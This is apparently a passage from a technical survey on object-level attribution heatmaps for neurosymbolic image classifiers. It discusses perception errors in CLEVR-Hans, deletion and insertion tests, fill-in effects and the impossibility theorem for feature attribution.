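In the second row, a slot covers the cube and has the right properties, but the value of `in(obj1,img)` is only 0.05. Raising that value would restore the class, so its derivative is large and the heatmap highlights the missed cube. This only works if some slot covers the cube, because otherwise the cube has no mask of its own and can't be highlighted.

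The merged object in the third row has values of 0.50 for "cube" and 0.45 for "cylinder". The rule requires two different objects, and the only other object on the list is the sphere, so the largest derivative is with respect to the sphere's value for "large". All the scores are tiny, but if the software rescales the heatmap, the irrelevant sphere becomes fully bright.

In the last row, the two slots that cover the cube act as two separate cubes. The slot with slightly higher values gets almost all the gradient, so only part of the cube seems to matter. This error is not visible in the class score. Splitting an object can also produce a wrong class when a rule involves counting. For example, one class in CLEVR-Hans7 requires three spheres in the left half of the picture, and a scene with two spheres could satisfy the rule if the network split one of them.

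Overconfidence is harder to detect in the heatmap. If all four required facts have a value of 0.99, all four derivatives are 0.97, whether or not the facts are true. A doubtful value, such as 0.50 for the cube's shape, would stand out because its derivative would be larger than the others. Overconfidence can also make heatmaps less sensitive to noise. Two cubes with values of 0.999 and 0.998 get derivatives of 0.52 and 0.48, and these derivatives barely change if noise leaves both values near 1.

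Stammer and colleagues rounded the values for shape, size and color, which removes small fluctuations. A drop from 0.95 to 0.92 then has no effect, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can change a fact completely. They did not round material or position, so noise in those values still reaches the reasoning module.

### How often perception errors change the class

NEUMANN's learned rules for CLEVR-Hans match the true ones, so its wrong decisions must come mainly from errors in the fact values. Its test accuracy is 97.43%, which suggests that perception errors change the decision in about 2.6% of cases. They may affect the heatmap more often, since an error such as a split cube can leave the decision correct.

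Stammer and colleagues' corrected model reached 91.31% test accuracy with predicted object tables and near-perfect accuracy with the true ones, though neither the paper nor its supplement gives the exact figure for the true tables. Other results make it harder to attribute the gap of almost nine percentage points to perception errors. With predicted tables, the same model reached 100% on the validation pictures. On the test pictures, it recognized 99% of class 2 and 100% of class 3 but only 84% of class 1, the class with the gray cube in training.

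If perception errors alone were responsible, they should also have lowered the validation accuracy, so they may have acted together with the confounder. When a model is trained on slightly unreliable shapes and sizes, gray remains useful as extra evidence, but it is missing from most test pictures. With true tables, the model would not need that extra evidence. Stammer and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, perception errors can affect which facts a model learns to use as well as the scores for a single picture.

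### Making the existence of an object uncertain

One way to handle missed and imaginary objects is to include the doubt in the reasoning. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, do this with DeepObjectLog, a system that learns from labels for whole images without labels for individual objects. For each slot $s_i$, it predicts a probability $\beta_i$ that the slot holds an object, along with probabilities for the object's class. It then computes the probability of an answer $y$ by summing over all combinations:

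$$p(y \mid s,\beta) = \sum_{c,o} p(y \mid c,o)\prod_i p(o_i \mid \beta_i)\,p(c_i \mid s_i,\beta_i).$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if slot $i$ holds an object and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_i$ is its class.

The derivative with respect to $\beta_i$ could serve as a score for the object's existence, separate from the scores for its properties. This score can be negative. Suppose the task is to add the digits in an image, and an empty slot counts as zero. Slot 1 certainly holds a 1. Slot 2 holds a digit with probability 0.5, and if it does, the digit is a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 otherwise. The probability that the sum is 1 is 0.55, and its derivative with respect to $\beta_2$ is −0.9 if the class probabilities stay fixed. The heatmap could mark slot 2 as a place where a digit would make a sum of 1 less likely. NEUMANN's scores for CLEVR-Hans, by contrast, are never negative.

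In the full system, $\beta_i$ can also affect the answer through the class probabilities, because DeepObjectLog multiplies the slot's vector by $\beta_i$ before classifying it. An analyst would have to decide whether the existence score should include this effect.

Existence probabilities alone do not prevent merging or splitting. Two slots that cover the same cube could both have a high $\beta_i$, and the formula would treat them as separate objects. Training on sums would discourage this, because counting a digit twice usually gives the wrong answer, but training on a rule that needs only one large cube would not.

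### Errors in the masks

Errors in the masks do not change NEUMANN's object scores, because the reasoning module does not use the masks. They only change where the heatmap is bright. If the sphere stands in front of the cube and the cube's slot takes a share of 0.40 at positions along the sphere's edge, the cube's score of 0.857 adds 0.34 to the heatmap there. The sphere then has a bright rim even though its own score is zero.

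In methods that pool pixel attributions, the same kind of error changes the scores themselves. In the bird photograph, the head had 400 pixels with a total attribution of 0.12. If the mask also included 200 pixels of empty sky, the mean would fall by a third and the total would stay the same. Missing 100 pixels of the head would reduce the total by a quarter without changing the mean.

Some perception networks return rectangular boxes instead of masks. Shindo and colleagues used such a network, YOLO, for the Kandinsky patterns, but they published heatmaps only for CLEVR-Hans. Using the boxes as masks would highlight a lot of background, because a circle fills about 79% of its box and an upright triangle fills half.

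Boxes can also overlap, whereas the shares in slot attention always add up to 1 at each position. If two nearby objects each have a score of 0.8, adding their scores gives 1.6 where their boxes overlap. The brightest part of the heatmap could then be a patch of background between the objects. Using the larger score at each position instead of the sum would avoid this.

### Does pooling make the scores steadier?

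Pooling helps when the noise differs from pixel to pixel. Suppose the bird's head has 400 pixels, each with an attribution of 0.0003 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003. A single pixel is almost useless, but the total for the head is 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.006. XRAI relies on a similar effect when it adds up positive and negative values over a region. The benefit is smaller if neighboring pixels fluctuate together. If the head consists of four blocks of 100 pixels that each move as a unit, the standard deviation rises to 0.06, half of the total.

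Pooling does not help when the gradient switches between objects. The two large cubes already have one score each, and the noise moves almost all the credit from one to the other. Adding the two scores would give a steady total, but the heatmap would no longer distinguish between the cubes.

When an object's score is instead the largest derivative among its facts, a small change in one fact's value can change which fact has that derivative. If the value for the cube's shape in the cube-and-cylinder scene rises from 0.90 to 0.96, the cube's score rises only from 0.857 to 0.866, but the largest derivative now belongs to its size instead of its shape. A label that names the decisive fact can therefore change even when the brightness barely changes. Printing all the facts with nearly equal derivatives would be safer than printing only the first.

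Steadiness alone is weak evidence that a heatmap is right. Kuturin and colleagues included a comparison map that is always a bright spot in the center, whatever the picture. This map is perfectly steady because it doesn't depend on the detector.

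## How can one test whether the highlighted objects drove the decision?

The most direct test is to remove an object and measure how much the class score falls. If the model classifies from a list of objects, one can delete the object from the list, which tests only the reasoning module, or from the picture, which also tests the perception network. In the picture, the removed pixels must be replaced with something.

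### Deleting an object from the list

One can test an object's effect by setting all its facts to zero, which deletes it from the list, and rerunning the reasoning module with the other facts unchanged. The resulting change in score is exact because it is the difference between two outputs of the same function. In the scene with the large cube, the large cylinder and the small sphere, deleting either the cube or the cylinder lowers NEUMANN's score from 0.771 to 0.018. Deleting the sphere leaves the score unchanged, so the heatmap passes the test in this scene.

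The test also takes little compute. Testing ten objects takes 11 runs, including one with the full list. Deleting each of the 165 facts separately takes 166 runs, which fit in one NEUMANN batch of 200. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer gradients when explaining a single picture.

Changing the large cube's color entry from gray to red, while keeping its shape and size, distinguishes a model that relies on the gray color from one that follows the true rule, because only the first model's score will change. Deleting the cube lowers both models' scores, so it doesn't show which model relies on the color.

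When the reasoning module is a neural network, a row of zeros fairly represents an absent object only if the module was trained on similar rows, such as those from empty slots.

### When two objects can fill the same role

Suppose the scene holds two large cubes and one large cylinder, and the class still requires one of each. The cubes match "large cube" with values of 0.99 and 0.95, and the cylinder matches its description with 0.99. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the deletions give these scores:

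| Deleted | Class score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.980 | |
| First cube | 0.940 | 0.040 |
| Second cube | 0.980 | 0.0002 |
| Both cubes | 0.018 | 0.962 |
| Cylinder | 0.018 | 0.962 |

Deleting objects one at a time identifies only the cylinder, because the need for a cube shows up only when both cubes are deleted. Testing pairs is feasible with ten objects, since the 45 pairs, the ten single deletions and the original add up to 56 runs. If there were three interchangeable cubes, one would have to delete triples, of which there are 120.

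Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, make a similar objection to deletion tests in general. The tests assume a unique set of important features, but there may be several.

The gradient heatmap for this scene gives the cylinder 0.99, the first cube 0.97 and the second cube 0.02. Deleting the first cube barely lowers the score, but an insertion test supports the heatmap: adding only the first cube and the cylinder to an empty list brings the score back to 0.980. The two tests can disagree about a heatmap because deletion tests whether objects are necessary, while insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

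### Why not just read the rule?

If a single rule decides the class and the facts are nearly certain, the best explanation is the grounding that fired: "object 1 is the large cube and object 2 is the large cylinder". It names each object's properties and role, and it leaves out the brightness differences that the perception network's confidence causes in the heatmap. The program already computes the value of every grounding, so finding the largest one takes no extra work. The heatmap only adds the objects' locations, which outlines labeled "object 1" and "object 2" would show just as well.

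The gradient adds more information when several rules compete. Suppose one rule has a weight of 0.60 and a grounding worth 0.90, and another has a weight of 0.55 and a grounding worth 0.96. The weighted values are 0.540 and 0.528, and at $\gamma = 0.01$ the soft disjunction gives them 77% and 23% of the gradient. Naming only the grounding with the higher weighted value would leave out a rule that supports the class almost as well. If an object appears in both groundings, its derivatives combine its roles in the two rules.

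When facts are uncertain, there may be no single grounding to report. Suppose the rule is "there is a large cube", the system computes exact probabilities, and five objects each have an independent probability of 0.5 of being a large cube. The score is $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$, although no single grounding has a probability above 0.5. The derivatives of the score with respect to the five probabilities are equal, which correctly reflects that all five objects contribute to the score, but each derivative is only about 0.06.

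A neural reasoning module has no explicit rule to inspect, but one can still test it by deleting objects, which is less prone to saturation than the gradient. Deletion requires a lot of computation during training, however. If one corrected a model's use of single facts, as Stammer and colleagues did, by deleting each of 165 facts, one pass through 9,000 pictures would take about 1.5 million runs. The gradient method gets all the derivatives from one backward pass per picture.

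Another option is to design the classifier so that the objects it used can be read off directly. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) presents OCEAN, in which two neural agents take turns selecting slots. Each agent's classifier receives only the selected slots, and the process can stop when both agents predict the same class with more than 70% confidence. On CLEVR-Hans, the process typically took two to four selections.

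The selected slots give an almost accurate account of what the classifier used. The networks that choose the slots see all of them, so the choice itself could carry information about objects the agents never select.

The restriction lowered accuracy. On the clean test pictures of CLEVR-Hans3, OCEAN reached 53% to 55%, compared with 86% to 89% for a classifier that used all the slots. In a survey, people guessed the predicted class correctly every time from OCEAN's explanations and rated them 4.5 out of 5 on average. The next best method, LIME, which estimates importance by hiding parts of the picture, got 4.0. These ratings show that people found the explanations clear, but not whether the explanations were correct.

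### Deleting an object from the picture

Deleting an object from the picture tests the whole model, and comparing the result with that of deleting the object from the list helps locate errors. If the score falls when the object is removed from the list but not when it is removed from the picture, the perception network may still be detecting it. If the score falls only when the object is removed from the picture, the edit has probably disturbed the facts about other objects. Comparing the lists of facts from before and after the edit shows which happened.

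The hard part of removing an object from an image is choosing what to put in its place. A gray square in place of a cube could easily look like a gray cube. Even the outline of the hole can reveal what was there, so Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, blur the hidden objects and smooth the edges of the mask. For computer-rendered scenes like those of CLEVR-Hans, rendering the scene again without the object is cleaner and also removes its shadow.

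Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, show how much the fill-in can matter. Their network marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water is usually dark. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how much the probability of water fell in the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. A patch that lowers this probability when replaced counts as important, and one that raises it counts as evidence against water. They tried five fill-ins, three of which show the range of results on pictures with wide rivers and other large bodies of water:

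| Fill-in | Result for water patches | Result for background patches |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value in the data | lower scores than background | the most important |
| Average background value | support the prediction | count against it |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | count against the prediction | support it |

The last two rows show exactly opposite results, although the network and the pictures are the same. The fill-ins differ in what they remove and what they add. The darkest value makes background look like water, while shuffling keeps a patch's brightness but breaks up its structure and any shoreline inside it. The other two fill-ins, a random constant drawn from the surroundings and a patch from another picture, mostly gave results similar to those from the average background value.

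Because Schlegel and Hänsch grouped the pictures partly by their scores under the average-background fill-in, the grouping itself produces some of the clear pattern in that row, but it does not produce the reversal under shuffling.

They then tested the maps by deleting regions, most important first, and tracking the overlap between predicted and true water, where 1 is perfect. For the pictures in the table, deleting the top 30% of regions in the average-background map reduced the overlap to about 0.3. With the darkest-value map, the overlap stayed fairly close to 0.8 and dropped sharply only after about 70% of the regions were deleted.

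Random noise did not work as a fill-in for this test, because the network labeled noisy regions as water whatever had been there before. Schlegel and Hänsch therefore replaced water with average background and background with average water. Replacing water with background should remove the water prediction almost automatically, which favors any map that ranks water first. The result is consistent with their conclusion that such maps are more faithful to the network, but it is not independent evidence for it.

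A reasonable precaution is to repeat the deletion with several fill-ins and report only the rankings that survive.

### Scoring segments by insertion and deletion

Since deletion can test a heatmap, one can also skip the gradient and build the heatmap from deletions. Hasić, in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, describes Any Segment Explanation, which divides a photograph with two versions of Segment Anything and treats whatever they miss as one more segment. For each segment $c$, it computes

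$$s_c = \underbrace{f(b + c) - f(b)}_{\text{insertion}} + \underbrace{f(x) - f(x - c)}_{\text{deletion}},$$

where $f$ is the score of the predicted class, $x$ is the photograph and $b$ is a blank baseline image. The expression $b + c$ means the baseline with the segment pasted in, and $x - c$ means the photograph with the segment blacked out. Ten segments need 22 runs of the classifier.

Insertion helps with substitutes when either one alone satisfies the rule. If the rule requires only a large cube, adding either of the two cubes to an empty list raises the score to at least 0.95, so both get high scores. But if the rule also requires a cylinder, adding a cube alone does nothing. The combined scores are then 0.962 for the cylinder, 0.040 for the first cube and 0.0002 for the second, the same as with deletion alone.

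Hasić reports that the new method takes an average of 1.57 seconds per photograph, while a method that estimates Shapley values for segments takes 60. The new method also did better on most insertion and deletion tests over 10,000 photographs. On ResNet-50, its deletion score was 8.99, compared with 23.80 for the Shapley-based method (lower is better). The claim that it won in every case is wrong, since on MobileNet it scored 6.61 and the Shapley-based method scored 6.00. The new method also had an advantage in these tests, because it ranks segments by nearly the same quantities that the tests measure.

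A related method by Hasić, CorrSHAP, tests only combinations of segments that look alike. On ResNet-50, it took 0.5 to 6 seconds, compared with 25 to 36 seconds for a standard Shapley estimate, with similar results on the insertion and deletion tests. This suits the two cubes, since objects that look alike are likely substitutes. It would miss substitutes that look different, such as a bed and a nightstand that each suggest a bedroom.

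Vasu and colleagues deal with substitutes more directly by searching for every minimal set of objects that preserves at least 95% of the class score when everything else is blurred. They write the result as a logical formula. For the scene with two cubes, it would be

(first cube and cylinder) or (second cube and cylinder).

The second pair qualifies because it keeps 96% of the original score. If the second cube's value were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the pair would keep only 94% and would not appear in the formula.

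The search adds one object at a time and keeps the three most promising sets at each size. With ten objects, it needs about 60 runs to examine sets of up to three, the most common size in their results. This works well if single objects raise the score a little. Under a strict rule like the one for the cube and the cylinder, each object alone leaves the score near zero, so the search has almost no basis for choosing between objects and could discard both the cube and the cylinder. Trying all 45 pairs would be safer and take fewer runs.

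To summarize a whole class, Vasu and colleagues list the sets of objects that explain the most pictures. For bedrooms, the most common sets were "bed" and "wall and bed". On new indoor and outdoor scenes, keeping one listed set preserved an average of 99% of the original score for the network VGG-19, and removing all the listed objects reduced the score to 11%. For a vision transformer, 31% remained after removing all the listed objects, so the list left out a good part of what that network used.

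In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compare deletion and gradient methods for explaining networks that outline objects. Their deletion method hides one grid cell at a time and measures how much the class probability falls inside the object. They tested each map by hiding the top-ranked 20% of the object's pixels. Deletion maps did best on this test, but one of the two gradient methods was faster, and its maps changed less when the picture changed slightly.

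An insertion test, which restored the same pixels to a blank image, instead ranked the other gradient method first, which produces broader maps. Sakib and colleagues therefore advise against using insertion as the only criterion. The same caution applies to their deletion test, because it suits maps made by deletion.

The number of runs differs widely between methods. The table assumes ten objects or segments, except for the grid, which does not depend on the number of objects:

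| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Delete each object | 11 |
| Any Segment Explanation | 22 |
| Delete each object and each pair | 56 |
| Search by Vasu and colleagues, up to three objects | about 60 |
| Hide each cell of a 14 × 14 grid | 197 |
| All subsets, for exact Shapley values | 1,024 |

### Pictures in which the important object is known

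One can also check an attribution method on models whose use of the objects is known in advance. In an early version of this test, in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones. Some attribution methods still produced maps that looked the same, so those maps could not have depended on what the network had learned. This result helped persuade researchers that a plausible heatmap is not enough to show what drove a decision.

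The randomization check is easy to pass, and object heatmaps need a modified version of it. Randomizing only the reasoning module leaves the perception network's sharp masks unchanged, and this alone may make the heatmaps look alike before and after. One should therefore compare the object scores instead of the heatmaps.

Yang and Kim went further by training networks that rely on different parts of the same pictures. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100,000 pictures thus had an object label and a scene label. They trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then removed the object or the scene:

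| Test pictures | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Scene replaced with gray | 93.1% | 9.8% |

The pasted object is essential to the object classifier and slightly harmful to the other network. A good attribution method should therefore give the object's region a much higher score for the object classifier. Yang and Kim rescaled each attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and scored each region by its mean attribution, so this is a test of pooled object scores.

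Grad-CAM separated the two networks better than any other heatmap method. The raw gradient did poorly, but averaging it over noisy copies of the picture improved the result. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept defined by example pictures, did slightly better than Grad-CAM but does not produce a heatmap.

Two other tests measured false positives. In the scene classifier, the region of a pasted object should get a lower score than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the raw gradient met this condition most often. Yang and Kim also designed dog-shaped patches that were clearly visible but hardly changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the raw gradient, including integrated gradients, gave the patch's region a much higher score in over 80% of the pictures.

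This last result may underrate integrated gradients. A patch can leave the output unchanged because its evidence for the class and its evidence against the class cancel out. Yang and Kim kept only the positive attributions, so a method that correctly found both kinds of evidence would still fail.

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, pasting a dog into every picture of one scene class for the first, two classes for the second, and so on up to ten. The dog is a useful clue to a bamboo forest if it appears only there, but not if it appears in every class. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six classes, but by at most two points when they appeared in seven or more. Yang and Kim describe this as a general decrease in importance, but it looks more like a sudden drop. The classifiers are therefore better suited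 to testing whether an explanation distinguishes important dogs from unimportant ones than to testing finer differences.

The same design would work for CLEVR-Hans. One could take a scene with a large cube, a large cylinder and a small sphere, and compute heatmaps for two rules, only one of which mentions the sphere. NEUMANN should pass this test easily, because facts that a rule doesn't mention get a derivative of exactly zero. The test would be more useful for a neural reasoning module.

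### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some popular attribution methods can be no better than random guessing for certain questions. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

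The question in the theorem is how the model behaves near the actual input, for example whether it is constant in one input or varies a lot. Three models with a single input show the difficulty. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1:

- Model A always returns 0.
- Model B falls from 0 to −0.5 as the input rises to 0.9, then climbs steeply and passes through 0 at an input of 1.
- Model C rises from 0 to 1 by an input of 0.5, then stays flat.

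Completeness fixes the attributions for models A, B and C at 0, 0 and 1, respectively. A and B get the same attribution, although only B is sensitive to small changes in the input. C gets a large attribution, although its output is flat around the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such counterexamples exist for every complete and linear method if the models can be any piecewise linear function, which many neural networks can represent. For any test that uses only the attributions,

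$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting that the model varies, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it doesn't. Guessing with a coin, fair or biased, makes the two sides equal. They also trained networks repeatedly on real data, including small photographs, and found that tests based on integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing.

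The theorem does not imply that integrated gradients fail for every model. NEUMANN's score for these rules never falls when a fact's value rises, so it cannot behave like model B, but it can come close to model C. In the earlier example with two cubes, where either was enough, the second cube had an attribution of 0.16 but a derivative of only 0.02. The attributions still divide the score among the objects, but an object's share cannot, in general, be used to predict the effect of a small change.

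The raw gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it is reliable only for very small changes.

Running the model again answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a model whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, $n$ runs within a distance $\delta$ of the actual input can achieve perfect specificity and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

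where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the effect to detect. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ten runs detect the effect 65% of the time and fifty runs detect it 99.5% of the time. For a reasoning module, fifty runs are a fraction of a batch.

Even a reliable deletion test shows only that the model used an object, not that the object is related to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, integrated gradients and deletion tests on pixels among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables. These variables have no statistical association with the class but help the model use other inputs. For example, a classifier that detects red cars might use a gray card in the picture to correct for the color of the light. Removing the card could change the decision, even though gray cards appear equally often with cars of every color.
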